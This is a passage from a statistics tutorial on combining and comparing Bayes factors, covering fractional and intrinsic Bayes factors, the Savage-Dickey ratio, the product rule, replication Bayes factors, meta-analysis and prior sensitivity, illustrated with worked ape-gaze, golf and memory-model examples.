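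The *fractional Bayes factor*, which Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 1995, needs no choice of training sample. It raises the whole likelihood to a small power b, say 2/22 for two looks in 22, and uses this fraction of the likelihood to train the prior. Each hypothesis gets the score

average of the likelihood / average of the likelihood^b

where both averages use the same improper prior. The constant cancels within each score. Since a hypothesis has one score for each b, fractional Bayes factors can be divided and multiplied if every comparison uses the same b. For the apes, b = 2/22 and the same improper prior as before give a factor of 6.0 against θ = 0.5. O'Hagan (1997), in *Properties of Intrinsic and Fractional Bayes Factors*, compares the two methods with particular attention to coherence.

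Replacing the average with an ordinary Bayes factor repairs the intrinsic version. Berger and Pericchi looked for fixed priors whose Bayes factors nearly match the arithmetic mean in large samples, and called them *intrinsic priors*. A model with a fixed intrinsic prior satisfies the third condition. The difficulty with the full model can return, because an intrinsic prior is built relative to a reference model. Liang and colleagues mention a scheme that uses the full model as the reference, so the full model's prior depends on the hypothesis under test.

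*Objective Bayesian Comparison of Order-Constrained Models in Contingency Tables* uses such a chain. It computes the Bayes factor for an unrestricted model against the null and the Bayes factor for an ordered model against the unrestricted one, then multiplies them to get the ordered model's Bayes factor against the null. Both steps use the same intrinsic prior with the same training sample size, so the unrestricted model's marginal likelihood cancels.

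### The Savage-Dickey ratio

When a null hypothesis fixes one parameter of a larger model, we can often find the Bayes factor without computing any marginal likelihood. The *Savage-Dickey ratio* divides the posterior density of the parameter at the null value by its prior density there, both under the larger model:

BF01 = posterior density at the null value / prior density at the null value

For the apes, this is the factor of 0.144 by which the data cut the plausibility of θ = 0.5 within H1.

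The ratio requires the larger model, including its prior on the nuisance parameters, to become the null model when the tested parameter takes the null value, as Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2022) state in *A General Approximation to Nested Bayes Factors with Informed Priors*. The ape example above has no nuisance parameter, so it meets this condition automatically. The condition can fail in the test of whether the two experiments have equal rates, even with team A's flat priors.

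Suppose we describe the difference between the experiments as one rate minus the other. The prior density of the difference at zero is 1 and the posterior density is 2.38, so the ratio of posterior to prior density favours equal rates by 2.4 to 1. This agrees with 0.00333/0.00140 from team A's analysis.

Many analysts would use the difference in log odds instead, since logistic regression works with log odds. The prior density of this difference at zero is 0.167 and the posterior density is 0.486, so the ratio is 2.9. Both calculations use the same data and the same two flat priors, but they differ in the prior on the common rate. Requiring equal log odds under two independent flat priors gives the common rate a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which puts more weight on rates in the middle than on rates near 0 or 1. The ratio of 2.9 is the correct Bayes factor for a null with that prior, but team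 A's null has a flat prior.

Heck (2019), in *A caveat on the Savage-Dickey density ratio*, warns that the same thing happens in a test that psychologists often run. The default Jeffreys-Zellner-Siow prior for multiple regression gives the coefficients a multivariate Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. To test one predictor, the null sets its coefficient to zero and gives the others a Cauchy prior of lower dimension. But if we condition the larger model's prior on that coefficient being zero, the others follow a t-distribution with lighter tails. The Savage-Dickey ratio therefore gives the Bayes factor for a different null. An earlier tutorial article had recommended the ratio as a general method for this case.

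Heck's generalized ratio multiplies the simple one by a correction for the difference between the two nuisance priors. In the ape example the correction is 0.81, which brings 2.9 back to 2.4. A reply in *Savage-Dickey method to test null (or other point hypotheses)*, a discussion among users of the statistical software Stan, says that the simple ratio is safe when the coefficients have independent priors. Fixing one coefficient then leaves the priors of the others unchanged.

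Al-Labadi and colleagues take the opposite view of the mismatch. They argue that someone who holds the larger model's prior has already committed to a prior for the nuisance parameters at the null value, so giving the null a different one would be contradictory. If the null uses the same prior, the Bayes factor equals the relative belief ratio under the larger model. This rule removes the mismatch, but the prior it prescribes depends on how we define the effect. For the apes, it is flat if the effect is a difference in rates and Beta(2, 2) if it is a difference in log odds, so two papers that both follow the rule could still have different nulls.

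### A reference other than the null

The shared hypothesis can be any hypothesis that meets the four conditions. Mulder and Gelissen (2018), in *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association*, compare several hypotheses about correlations, such as different orderings of the links between satisfaction with life, leisure and relationships. They first compute a Bayes factor for each hypothesis against the same unconstrained model. Ordered hypotheses suit this method well, because the Bayes factor for each one against the unconstrained model is its fit divided by its complexity.

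H1 can likewise be the common comparison for the ape data, without involving H0. Relative to H1, the Bayes factor is 1.99 for H+ and 1/94 for the opposite hypothesis, H−, so H+ predicted the looks 187 times as well as H−.

Morey's software can also compare each model with the full model. In the guinea pig data, removing the interaction between the dose and the source of vitamin C from the full model gives a Bayes factor of 0.385, so the Bayes factor for keeping it is 2.60. The software gives each model the same prior whichever model it is compared with, so other ways of computing this Bayes factor should agree. Dividing the two models' Bayes factors against the null gives 2.55. A separate run of the two models gives 2.79, and a run with fifty times as many random samples gives 2.74.

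### Numerical error and verbal labels

The four guinea pig figures differ because each marginal likelihood is a random estimate. If two Bayes factors have independent errors of 10 per cent, their quotient has an error of about 14 per cent, and a chain of four such factors has an error of about 20 per cent. The stated errors can also be too small. For the quotient of 2.55, the stated errors were 1.58 and 1.01 per cent, which combine to about 1.9 per cent, but the longest run gave a value 7 per cent higher.

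Approximations can be further off. Bartoš and Wagenmakers reanalysed a trial that added the drug cetuximab to chemotherapy for colon cancer. The Bayes factor for the null against an informed one-sided alternative was 61.8 with a slow, accurate method and 63.2 with their own fast approximation. A third method, which had to ignore the restriction to positive effects, gave 23.4. If one paper reported 61.8 and another 23.4, dividing the two would give a Bayes factor of 2.6 between two copies of the same hypothesis.

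Verbal labels lose even more information. On the current scale in psychology, the evidence is anecdotal for Hr over H1, moderate for H1 over H0, and strong for Hr over H0. But an anecdotal factor times a moderate one is not always strong, since 1.2 × 3.5 is only 4.2, which is still moderate. Two moderate factors can multiply to anything from 9 to 100, which could be moderate, strong or very strong.

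### Checking two published Bayes factors

Before dividing or multiplying two published Bayes factors, a reader can go through these questions:

1. Do both use the same observations, after exclusions and on the same scale, with no part of the data set aside to train a prior?
2. What exactly is the shared hypothesis in each paper? Is it a null, a full model, or "all the others"?
3. Does the shared hypothesis have the same prior on every parameter in both papers, including the nuisance parameters and any restriction to one direction?
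4. Does any model's prior change with its rival, as in full-based regression?
5. Does any parameter that only one of the models contains have an improper prior?
6. Did the same method compute both factors, and are the numerical errors small compared with the difference that matters?

If the papers also report the third comparison, readers can catch many failures by checking that BFr1 × BF10 × BF0r equals 1, apart from rounding. It must, because every marginal likelihood appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. With the right values for the apes, the product is 2.4 × 6.92 / 16.4, or about 1. With the one-sided 13.8 in place of 6.92, it is about 2.

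## Multiplying Bayes factors across data sets

The chains in the previous section linked several hypotheses through one data set. Researchers with two studies often want to keep the same two hypotheses and add data instead. For the apes, the two experiments together favour H1 over H0 by a factor of 18.96. Multiplying the default Bayes factors, 1.153 from experiment 1 and 6.92 from experiment 2, gives only 7.98.

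### The product rule

Write d1 and d2 for the data of the two experiments. The probability of both under H1 is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

P(d1, d2 | H1) = P(d1 | H1) × P(d2 | d1, H1)

The same holds for H0, and dividing one equation by the other gives

BF10(d1, d2) = BF10(d1) × BF10(d2 | d1)

The last factor compares the two hypotheses' forecasts of experiment 2, given the data from experiment 1. It is like the one-step-ahead forecast, with a whole experiment in place of a single look. To compute it, we use each hypothesis's posterior distribution from experiment 1 as its prior distribution for experiment 2. Under H1 this gives the prior of Hr, while H0 stays the same.

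| | Experiment 1, 20 of 30 | Experiment 2, given experiment 1 | Experiment 2 on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under H1 | 0.0323 | 0.1033 | 0.0435 |
| Probability under H0 | 0.0280 | 0.00628 | 0.00628 |
| BF10 | 1.153 | 16.448 | 6.92 |

The correct product is 1.153 × 16.448 = 18.96. Ly and colleagues check this by treating the two experiments as one, with 37 looks at the target out of 52. The probability of that count is 1/53 under H1 and 0.000995 under H0, so the Bayes factor is again 18.96.

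The order of the experiments affects the individual Bayes factors but not their product. If we start with experiment 2, it contributes 6.92 and experiment 1 then contributes 2.74. Experiment 1's result of 20 looks in 30 gives a Bayes factor of 1.153 for someone who begins with a flat prior, and 2.74 for someone who already knows that 17 of 22 apes looked at the target in experiment 2. *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a post on Bayesian Spectacles, points out that getting the same product in either order depends on the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior distribution, which critics usually consider its main weakness.

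### What the wrong product measures

Multiplying 1.153 by 6.92 gives 7.98, which is a correct Bayes factor for a different hypothesis. The multiplication averages the likelihood over the flat prior separately in each experiment. This is right if each experiment has its own θ, drawn independently from the flat prior, so that we learn nothing about the second θ from the first experiment. The product compares that hypothesis with θ = 0.5 in both experiments. Few people would believe that the two θs are unrelated when similar films were shown to nearly the same animals.

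Dividing the right answer by the wrong one shows how they are related:

18.96 / 7.98 = (1.153 × 16.448) / (1.153 × 6.92) = 16.448 / 6.92 = 2.4

The factor for experiment 1 cancels, leaving BFr0 divided by BF10, which is BFr1. The wrong product is too small by a factor of BFr1, which measures how much better Hr predicted experiment 2 than H1 did. This factor, 2.4, is also the Bayes factor for one common θ against two separate ones, so it matches the result of the earlier test of equal rates with flat priors.

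Ly and colleagues list four questions that one can ask about a replication, and the ape data give a different number for each.

| Question | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Does experiment 2 show an effect, ignoring experiment 1? | 6.92 |
| Does experiment 2 show an effect, given experiment 1? | 16.4 |
| Do the two experiments together show an effect? | 18.96 |
| Do the two experiments have the same θ, or separate ones? | 2.4 for the same |

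The wrong product can also be too large. Suppose only 5 of the 22 apes in experiment 2 had looked at the target. The flat prior is symmetric, so BF10 for that experiment would still be 6.92 and the product would still be 7.98. But the combined count would be 25 of 52, which favours H0 over a single unknown θ by 5.6 to 1.

### Jeffreys's warning

Jeffreys warned against multiplying Bayes factors in this way in an article of 1938, and he explained the problem at length in *Theory of Probability*. He imagined a researcher who tests for an even chance with 1,000 observations and then splits them into nine groups. His approximate formula for the Bayes factor in favour of an even chance is

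K = √(2n/π) × e^(−χ²/2)

where n is the number of observations and χ² is the squared distance from an even chance, measured in standard errors. With about 547 successes in 1,000, the distance is three standard errors and K is 0.28, or 3.6 to 1 against an even chance. If each group has the same proportion of successes, each is only one standard error from an even chance, and K is 5.1 in its favour. Multiplying the nine values gives 2.3 million to 1 in favour of a hypothesis that the full data count against.

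Jeffreys explained that the first group of data changes the alternative hypothesis. The weights under that hypothesis are initially spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the first group concentrates them around the observed proportion. The test on the second group must start from these updated weights. He concluded, "We cannot therefore combine tests by simply multiplying the values of K."

Researchers still make the mistake. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015), in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, mention an analysis that multiplied Bayes factors to present evidence for extrasensory perception. They illustrate the error with four near-exact and five exact attempts to replicate a claim that lonely people take warmer baths and showers.

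| Replications | Participants | Product of the separate Bayes factors for the null | Bayes factor for the null from the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four near-exact | 1,153 | 1,207 | 16.2 |
| Five exact | 1,920 | 2,188 | 29.5 |

The alternative hypothesis makes every correlation from −1 to 1 equally likely. If the true correlation is close to zero, most of that probability is on values far from the truth, and multiplying the studies' Bayes factors penalises the alternative for this once per study. A proper analysis updates the prior after each study, so the penalty is heavy only at the start, because the first study already rules out most of the range.

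### When plain multiplication is right

If both hypotheses fix every parameter, there are no weights to update, and we can multiply the Bayes factors from separate studies. Suppose a theory had fixed θ at exactly 0.75 in advance. Against θ = 0.5, experiment 1 gives a Bayes factor of 3.25 and experiment 2 gives 30.8. Their product is 100, which is also the Bayes factor for the combined data, 37 looks in 52.

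The observations must also be independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The ape data may not meet this condition, since nearly the same animals took part in both experiments. If an ape that tends to look at the target does so in both films, its second look partly repeats the information in the first. The pooled Bayes factor of 18.96 has the same problem, because it was calculated as if all 52 looks were independent, so it probably overstates the evidence about apes in general.

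### The replication Bayes factor

Verhagen and Wagenmakers (2014), in *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt*, proposed the second factor in the product rule as a measure of whether a replication has succeeded. This *replication Bayes factor* compares the sceptic with a proponent who has learned from the original study. For the apes, it is BFr0 = 16.4.

The apes are an easy case because the posterior from experiment 1 is a Beta distribution, which a user can type into a statistics program as the next prior. The posterior for the effect size in a t-test has no such standard form. Verhagen and Wagenmakers approximated it with a normal curve, a method that is hard to extend to more complicated designs. Ly and colleagues avoid the problem by rearranging the product rule:

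BF10(d2 | d1) = BF10(d1, d2) / BF10(d1)

A researcher computes an ordinary Bayes factor for the combined data and divides it by the one for the original data. Any program that computes ordinary Bayes factors is sufficient.

Ly and colleagues apply this to a study of superstition in golf. The original experiment had 28 people. Those who heard that their ball had been lucky so far made 65 per cent of their putts, against 48 per cent for the others. The p-value was 0.042, but the Bayes factor for an effect was only 1.820. A replication with 124 people found a difference of 2 percentage points. The combined data have a Bayes factor of 0.318, so the replication Bayes factor is 0.318/1.820 = 0.175. The null hypothesis predicted the replication 5.7 times as well as the proponent.

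Their other example tests the idea that people judge valuable things to be rarer. The original researchers made either flowers or birds valuable to each participant and then asked which were fewer. Among participants for whom flowers were valuable, 15 of 27 said there were fewer flowers, compared with 8 of 29 among those for whom birds were valuable. The pattern reversed in the replication, where 11 of 27 in the flowers group and 14 of 24 in the birds group said there were fewer flowers.

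| Study | Original BF10 | Combined BF10 | Replication BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 1.153 | 18.96 | 16.4 |
| Golf | 1.820 | 0.318 | 0.175 |
| Flowers and birds | 2.880 | 0.298 | 0.103 |

The flower and bird data favour the null over the proponent by 9.7 to 1. The program that Ly and colleagues used for such tables accepts only one number as its prior setting, so it could not take the original posterior as a prior. A reviewer of their article checked the result by approximating both the original posterior and the new likelihood with normal curves for the log odds ratio, and also got a Bayes factor of 0.10 for the proponent over the null.

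A replication Bayes factor tests the original result as published, so it depends heavily on which original study is used. The claim about warm baths came from two studies, one of 51 students with a correlation of 0.57 and one of 41 people from the community with a correlation of 0.37. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the five exact replications together favour the null by about 31,000 to 1 over a hypothesis based on the first study, but by only 70 to 1 over one based on the second.

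Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, decided against this kind of prior when they compared 72 published psychology studies with their replications. Journals prefer significant results, so published effects tend to be too large, and a proponent who takes them at face value will predict replications badly even if a smaller effect is real. Etz and Vandekerckhove instead gave the original and the replication the same standard prior, and no replication then provided strong evidence for the null. Etz had earlier used the original posteriors as priors and found strong evidence for the null in about 20 per cent of the replications. Much of that difference could be due to inflated estimates in the original studies rather than absent effects.

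### What the shortcut assumes

Ly and colleagues prove that dividing Bayes factors and updating the prior give the same answer if the two data sets are *exchangeable* and share one effect. Data are exchangeable if rearranging them would not change their joint probability, so it does not matter which observations came from which study. This assumption is reasonable for a close replication but not for one that changes the task or population.

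The assumption covers nuisance parameters as well as the effect under test. The original method of Verhagen and Wagenmakers updates only the effect size, while the shortcut updates every parameter under both H0 and H1. Updating every parameter is more complete if the parameters stay the same, but can mislead if they change. Ly and colleagues give the example of a replication in which the effect is the same but everyone responds 150 milliseconds more slowly.

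For example, suppose an experiment has two groups of 50 people whose average response times differ by 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 100 within each group. The replication has the same numbers, apart from the delay of 150 milliseconds. Pooling the raw times mixes fast and slow people within each group and raises the standard deviation to 125. The t-value for the combined data is then 2.8, compared with 3.5 if we first subtract each study's average from its data.

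*Bayesian Evidence Synthesis for the common effect model* (Nikolakopoulos, Edmar and Ntzoufras, 2021) gives a formula for converting such t-values into Bayes factors. With a normal prior on the effect size with standard deviation 1, the original study has a Bayes factor of 3.7. The combined Bayes factor is 55 with the averages subtracted and 6.7 without. Dividing by 3.7 gives a replication Bayes factor of 15 with the averages subtracted and 1.8 without, although the replication reproduced the effect exactly.

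Correlations have the same weakness. If people in a replication earn $10,000 more and weigh 15 pounds less than those in the original study, the correlation between income and weight may be the same in both studies, but the pooled data form two clouds with a different correlation. Ly and colleagues recommend centring each study's data before combining them.

### Common, fixed and random effects

Statisticians who combine studies, a practice known as *meta-analysis*, choose between three assumptions about the true effects. Their names vary between fields, and Ly and colleagues use "fixed effect" for the first of the three. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues distinguish them as follows:

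| Model | True effects | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | All studies share one effect | The shared effect is zero |
| Fixed effects | Each study has its own effect, unrelated to the others | Every study's effect is zero |
| Random effects | Each study's effect comes from a distribution around an average | The average effect is zero |

The product rule with updating, which gave 18.96, applies to the common-effect model. The plain product, 7.98, is correct for the fixed-effects model.

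For this reason, *A tutorial on aggregating evidence from conceptual replication studies using the product Bayes factor* (Van Lissa, Clapper and Kuiper) recommends the plain product when studies differ too much in population, design and measures for their effects to be pooled sensibly. The product then measures support for the claim that a theory's prediction holds in every study.

Heck and Groot point out in *Specifying meaningful joint hypotheses across studies*, a conference paper from July 2026, that multiplying Bayes factors also combines the alternative hypotheses, and the combined alternative may not be one that anyone holds. Suppose we compare "apes favour the target" with "apes favour the distractor" in each experiment. The Bayes factors are 27 and 187, and their product is about 5,100. The alternative in this combined comparison is that apes favour the distractor in both experiments.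 If we instead give equal weight to the three ways the theory could fail (in experiment 1 only, in experiment 2 only, or in both), the Bayes factor falls to 71.

Random-effects models assume that the effects in different studies are related but not identical, so the results of one study are informative about the next, but less so than if the effects were identical. For the apes, suppose each experiment's θ comes from a Beta distribution with mean μ. Under H0, μ is now 0.5, and under H1, all values of μ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The table shows how the evidence changes as θ varies more between experiments. It gives the probability of the data under each hypothesis as a multiple of their probability when θ is exactly 0.5 in both experiments.

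| Standard deviation of θ between experiments, if μ = 0.5 | Under H0 | Under H1 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common effect) | 1 | 18.96 | 18.96 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 18.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.11 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 2.0 |

BF10 falls mostly because H0 predicts the data better once the model lets the rate differ between experiments. Results of 20 of 30 and 17 of 22 are then less surprising even if the average rate is 0.5, because both films may happen to have drawn apes to the target. Only more experiments, with different films and preferably different apes, could show whether the average rate is above 0.5.

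Two experiments also provide little information about how much θ varies, so the result depends on what the researcher assumes. The researcher can average over the possibilities. If standard deviations of 0 and 0.11 are equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor is (18.96 + 14.6)/(1 + 7.1), or 4.1. Ly and colleagues refer readers to extensions of their method that use random effects and this kind of averaging.

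*Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses*, a recent overview, describes Bayes factors as well suited to meta-analysis because researchers can keep updating them as studies come in, though few meta-analysts use them yet. The product rule still holds with random effects, but after each new study analysts must update the weights on the spread between studies as well as those on the average effect.

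## Disputes over priors and over what counts as predictive success

The width of H1's prior distribution can decide which hypothesis a Bayes factor favours, even when it hardly affects the estimate of the effect. Suppose an experiment gives an estimate that lies z standard errors from zero, with normally distributed error. Under H0 the true effect is zero, and under H1 it has a normal prior centred on zero, with a variance r times the squared standard error. A large r means the prior is wide compared with the standard error.

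Measured in standard errors, the forecast of the estimate under H0 is a normal curve with variance 1. Under H1 the uncertainty about the effect is added to the error, so the curve has variance 1 + r. BF10 is the height of the second curve at z divided by the height of the first:

BF10 = (1 + r)^(−1/2) × exp(z² r / (2(1 + r)))

The first factor is the penalty for spreading the forecast over a wider range, and the second is the gain from allowing effects near the observed one. The gain cannot exceed exp(z²/2), but the penalty keeps growing with r.

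| BF10 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| z = 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| z = 4 | 39 | 434 | 274 | 30 |

The ape result is close to the middle row, since 17 looks in 22 lie 2.56 standard errors from an even split. With a normal prior centred on zero, BF10 for z = 2.5 peaks at 5.5 when r is about 5, and the data favour H0 from r of about 510 upwards. For z = 2, which has a p-value of 0.046, BF10 cannot exceed 2.2 with such a prior. But a wide enough prior can make the evidence for H0 as strong as one likes.

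With z = 2.5, raising r from 100 to 10,000 lowers the Bayes factor almost tenfold but moves the posterior mean under H1 only from 2.48 to 2.50 standard errors.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley effect

A researcher can increase r by widening the prior without changing the study, as Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957. r also grows when the study gets larger and the prior stays the same, because the squared standard error is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Dennis Lindley drew attention to this second case in the same year, and Jeffreys's tests already behaved that way, so most writers call it the Jeffreys-Lindley effect or paradox.

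If the prior has the same standard deviation as the individual measurements, r equals the sample size. Ten measurements with z = 2.5 then favour H1 by 5.2 to 1, and 10,000 measurements with the same z favour H0 by 4.4 to 1, although the p-value is 0.012 in both cases. For the apes and the flat prior of H1, the evidence would be evenly balanced if 54.4 per cent of about 800 apes looked at the target.

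A result can be statistically significant against H0 and still favour H0 over H1, because it can be surprising under both hypotheses and a p-value measures only how surprising it is under H0. With r = 10,000, H1 leads us to expect an estimate some 100 standard errors from zero. Only 2 per cent of results under H1 would fall within 2.5 standard errors of zero, and only 1.2 per cent of results under H0 would fall further away than that.

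This result also depends on z staying the same as the sample grows. If there is a real effect of fixed size, z grows with the square root of the sample size, and the exponential soon outweighs the penalty for the wide prior. With a true effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, 10,000 measurements would give a z of about 10 and a Bayes factor of about 5 × 10^19 for H1. Large samples therefore don't work against a true H1. Bartlett's case is more troubling, because researchers often choose a very wide prior to avoid committing themselves, and that choice favours H0. An improper prior is the limiting case.

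### An informed prior against a default

We can compare two alternatives in the same model. The informed one has a prior centred on 2.5 standard errors with r = 1, and the default one has a prior centred on zero with r = 10.

| Observed z | Informed against H0 | Default against H0 | Informed against default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 1/6.7 | 1/3.3 | 1/2.0 |
| −1 | 1/18 | 1/2.1 | 1/8.7 |

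The informed prior predicts the data better than the default when z is between 0.63 and 5.48, by a factor of at most 3.3. The chance that z falls in that range is 97 per cent if the true effect is 2.5 standard errors and 26 per cent if there is no effect.

An informed prior can strengthen the evidence for H0, although people often suspect that it is a device for finding effects. In the second row, where the estimate is exactly zero, the informed analysis gives twice as much evidence for H0 as the default one, because the informed hypothesis rules out more.

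### Default alternatives in published papers

Most researchers use a default alternative hypothesis. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, looked at the ten latest empirical papers in *Psychological Science* that contained the phrase "Bayes factor". All ten used a default alternative, and most seemed to report the Bayes factor to present a non-significant result as support for the null hypothesis.

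He reanalysed three of them. In the first, sixteen people pointed at tilted objects, and the researchers reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 for the null hypothesis that the direction of tilt made no difference. The confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.32 to 0.67 standard deviations, so the study could not exclude a sizeable effect in either direction. The data were 1.3 times as likely if the effect was 0.2 as if it was zero. A second paper, on heart rates after a card game, had a similar Bayes factor and an interval from −0.18 to 0.48.

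The third paper tested whether young children return a favour. Children had one sticker to give to one of four characters, and 28 per cent gave it to the character who had given them one, against 25 per cent expected by chance. The study was informative, because the interval ruled out anything above 32 per cent, yet the Bayes factor was about 5 for the null, much as in the other two. Simonsohn concludes that a reader who sees only a default Bayes factor cannot tell an informative study from an uninformative one. He recommends plotting how well every possible effect size predicts the data compared with an effect of zero, and notes that the Bayes factor is an average of the values in that plot.

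The Bayes factor of 4.2 is correct as a comparison with the default prior, which gives much of its weight to large effects that the pointing data do make unlikely. It is not evidence against small effects. If we replace the default with a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.2 in favour of the null, which is almost no evidence. The researchers were wrong to tell readers that the data support the null without adding "over large effects". Defenders of the default reply that anyone can change it, but Simonsohn's count of ten out of ten shows that people rarely do.

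Ten papers are a small sample. The 2024 review of 167 psychology articles, which looked for misuse of the Bayes factor, found plenty.

| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Presenting evidence for one hypothesis without mentioning its rival | 62.3% |
| Concluding from the Bayes factor that an effect does or does not exist | 35.3% |
| Justifying a prior only by its being the default | 35.3% |
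| Not mentioning the prior at all | 29.9% |
| Interpreting the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 20.4% |
| Reading an inconclusive Bayes factor as evidence of no effect | 3.6% |

The reviewers classed the third practice as a habit, not an error. Even without counting it, 149 of the 167 articles had at least one error. The last row does not answer Simonsohn, although it appears to favor the defenders. The reviewers called a Bayes factor inconclusive if it lay between about 1/3 and 3, and his examples were all around 4 or 5.

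The reviewers suggest, from discussion among themselves and without having asked the researchers, that researchers carry over habits from significance testing, want a clear yes or no, and are short of space. The problem in the fourth row is the most serious, because a reader who does not know the prior does not know which hypothesis the data favoured or counted against, and cannot compare the result with anyone else's.

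### The prior as part of the theory

Wolf Vanpaemel defended the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior in 2010. In his view, a theory about a psychological quantity should imply which values of that quantity are plausible, and the prior distribution should express this. Different priors then express different theories, and a measure of evidence that gave them the same score would ignore a difference in what they predict.

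Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, apply this view to models of memory. In the experiments, people study words from two sources, such as a male and a female voice, and later say which source each word came from. The model has one parameter for the probability of remembering the source and another for that of guessing a particular source. If both voices spoke equally often, people should guess each about half the time. The usual default prior, however, makes all average guessing rates from 0 to 1 equally likely.

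The default has a worse fault, which is hard to see from its formula. The model puts each person's probability on a transformed scale and lets people vary around the group average. On that scale, a standard normal curve corresponds to a flat prior on the average probability, which looks harmless. But if people vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2, this supposedly vague prior predicts that 46 per cent of them will have a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, meaning they almost never or almost always guess a given voice. Sarafoglou and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to catch such consequences before collecting real data.

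*A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research*, by Heck, Boehm and colleagues (2023), shows how the choice of prior affects the Bayes factor, using an invented test of extrasensory perception in which 26 of 40 people pick the correct one of two cards. An alternative hypothesis that makes all success rates from 0 to 1 equally likely has a Bayes factor of 1.16 against the null hypothesis of pure guessing. One that expects a weak effect, with rates between 0.50 and 0.60, has a Bayes factor of 2.83. Neither should convince a sceptic, since someone who gave extrasensory perception a 10 per cent chance beforehand would end at 11 per cent with the first alternative and 24 per cent with the second.

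Vanpaemel's defence works best where a theory specifies its parameters. Many psychological theories predict only a direction, as Meehl complained, so the researcher has to supply the rest of the prior. Two researchers testing what they both call the facial feedback hypothesis could choose different priors, and each would report a correct Bayes factor for a slightly different claim. Bayes factors should be sensitive to the prior in this way, but readers need to know which claim was tested.

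### How much experts disagree

If priors come from experts, results may depend on which experts one asks. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*. They interviewed six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, two each from social psychology, cognitive neuroscience and developmental psychology. Each expert imagined a typical "small-to-medium" effect in their own field and placed virtual chips on a grid of effect sizes, putting more chips on more plausible values. Software fitted a curve to the chips, and the experts could then adjust the curve.

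The six curves for the difference between two groups were centred at 0.10, 0.31, 0.41, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.60 standard deviations. Three experts put more than 70 per cent of their weight on effects above 0.5, the conventional value for a medium effect. One social psychologist expected effects close to zero.

Stefan and colleagues then applied the six priors and a default prior to 855 published t-tests and 855 published correlations. For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90 per cent of the tests. The lowest agreement, 77.5 per cent, was between the expert who expected tiny effects and the one who expected the largest correlations.

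The priors agreed less often on the strength of the evidence. Stefan and colleagues called evidence strong if the Bayes factor was above 10 or below 1/10, and checked how often two priors led to the same conclusion, which could be strong evidence for one hypothesis, strong evidence for the other, or neither. Many pairs agreed in over 90 per cent of the tests, but the most distant pair agreed in only 46.5 per cent of the correlations. No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

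The largest absolute differences between experts' Bayes factors matter least. For a correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 260, one expert's prior gave a Bayes factor of 110,157 and another's gave 60,436. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.8, so the first expert predicted the data only 1.8 times as well as the second. If H0 and H1 were equally probable beforehand, the probability of an effect is above 0.9999 with either expert's prior.

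These figures probably understate the disagreement in practice. All six experts worked at one university, and the interviewers told them to assume that the effect existed, had a known direction and was small to medium. Researchers often disagree on those points.

The usual response is a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation over a range of priors and reports all the results. In the 2024 review's worked example, the Bayes factor for no difference between two groups is 3.7, and it varies between about 3 and 7 as the scale of the prior goes from 0.5 to 1.5. For experiment 2 with the apes, we can use symmetric Beta priors that range from U-shaped to fairly narrow around 0.5.

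| Prior for θ | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF10 after 17 of 22 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

All five are moderate evidence against random looking, and the one-sided and informed alternatives gave 13.8 and 16.4. So the direction of the ape result does not depend on the choice of prior, although its strength varies fourfold.

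A sensitivity analysis is useful only if its range consists of priors that someone might defend. In the normal model, widening the prior without limit always ends in evidence for H0, so a plot that extends to wide enough priors makes any significant result look fragile.

### Which forecasts should count

Critics also object to the kind of prediction that a Bayes factor rewards. Elsewhere, statisticians usually judge predictions by *cross-validation*, which fits a model to part of the data and scores its forecasts of the rest. Leave-p-out cross-validation holds out every possible set of p observations in turn and averages the scores. Fong and Holmes proved that, with logarithmic scoring, the log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages over every p from 1 to the size of the data set.

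The three looks from the one-step-ahead example, two at the target and one at the distractor, are enough to check this.

| Looks held out | Looks used for training | Average log score, H1 | Average log score, H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.924 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.868 | −0.693 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Sum | | −2.485 | −2.079 |

In the first row, when the held-out look is at the target, the other two looks are one of each kind, so H1 gives it a probability of 1/2. When the held-out look is at the distractor, the other two are both at the target, so H1 gives it 1/4. The sums are the logarithms of the two marginal likelihoods, 1/12 and 1/8. For 22 apes there are over four million sets to hold out, but one integral gives the same result as scoring them all.

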